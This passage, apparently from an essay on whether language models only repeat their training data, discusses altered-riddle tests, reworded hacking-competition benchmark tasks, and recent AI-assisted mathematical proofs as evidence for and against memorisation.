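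The comparison with people also has a weakness. The researchers excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, but the models had probably seen most of the riddles in training. People who know a riddle by heart might also mistakenly give the original answer to the altered version. Some altered questions are odd, such as "What do you call a fly with wings?", although the scoring accepted any logically valid answer.

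None of the nine models used a thinking mode, so the results may not apply to models that do. One of the newest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 91% right overall and usually recognised when there was no trick, so the tendency is not inherent in language models.

Changing only a task's wording gives weaker evidence. *Reveree* (2026) tested models on hacking-competition tasks, in which the solver analyses a program to find a hidden string. Models could recall some of the strings in one collection from the task descriptions alone. Yet when researchers renamed and paraphrased those tasks, no model's success rate changed by more than 5 percentage points. Either the models could also solve most of the tasks by analysis, as *Reveree* concludes, or they still recognised some of them after the rewording. Changing the hidden strings would help to distinguish these explanations.

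### New mathematical results

The clearest evidence against pure repetition comes from mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. These include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November 2026 with the company's internal Claude models. A problem listed as open may already have a solution in the training text. Mathematicians had solved some of Paul Erdős's problems years before a website stopped listing them as open (Quanta Magazine, 2026). But everyone could hardly have overlooked a published proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Only 21% of the 372 results that OpenAI released in October were counterexamples (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026), so most were not lucky finds of a single exception. The new proofs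 use known methods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognises a technique from his own work in two of OpenAI's solutions, to problems that have almost nothing in common. A model that only repeated its corpus could not have applied the technique to either. But these results don't show how a model chooses an article or orders two adjectives. A model that can prove a new theorem may still write "the general population" just because the phrase is common.
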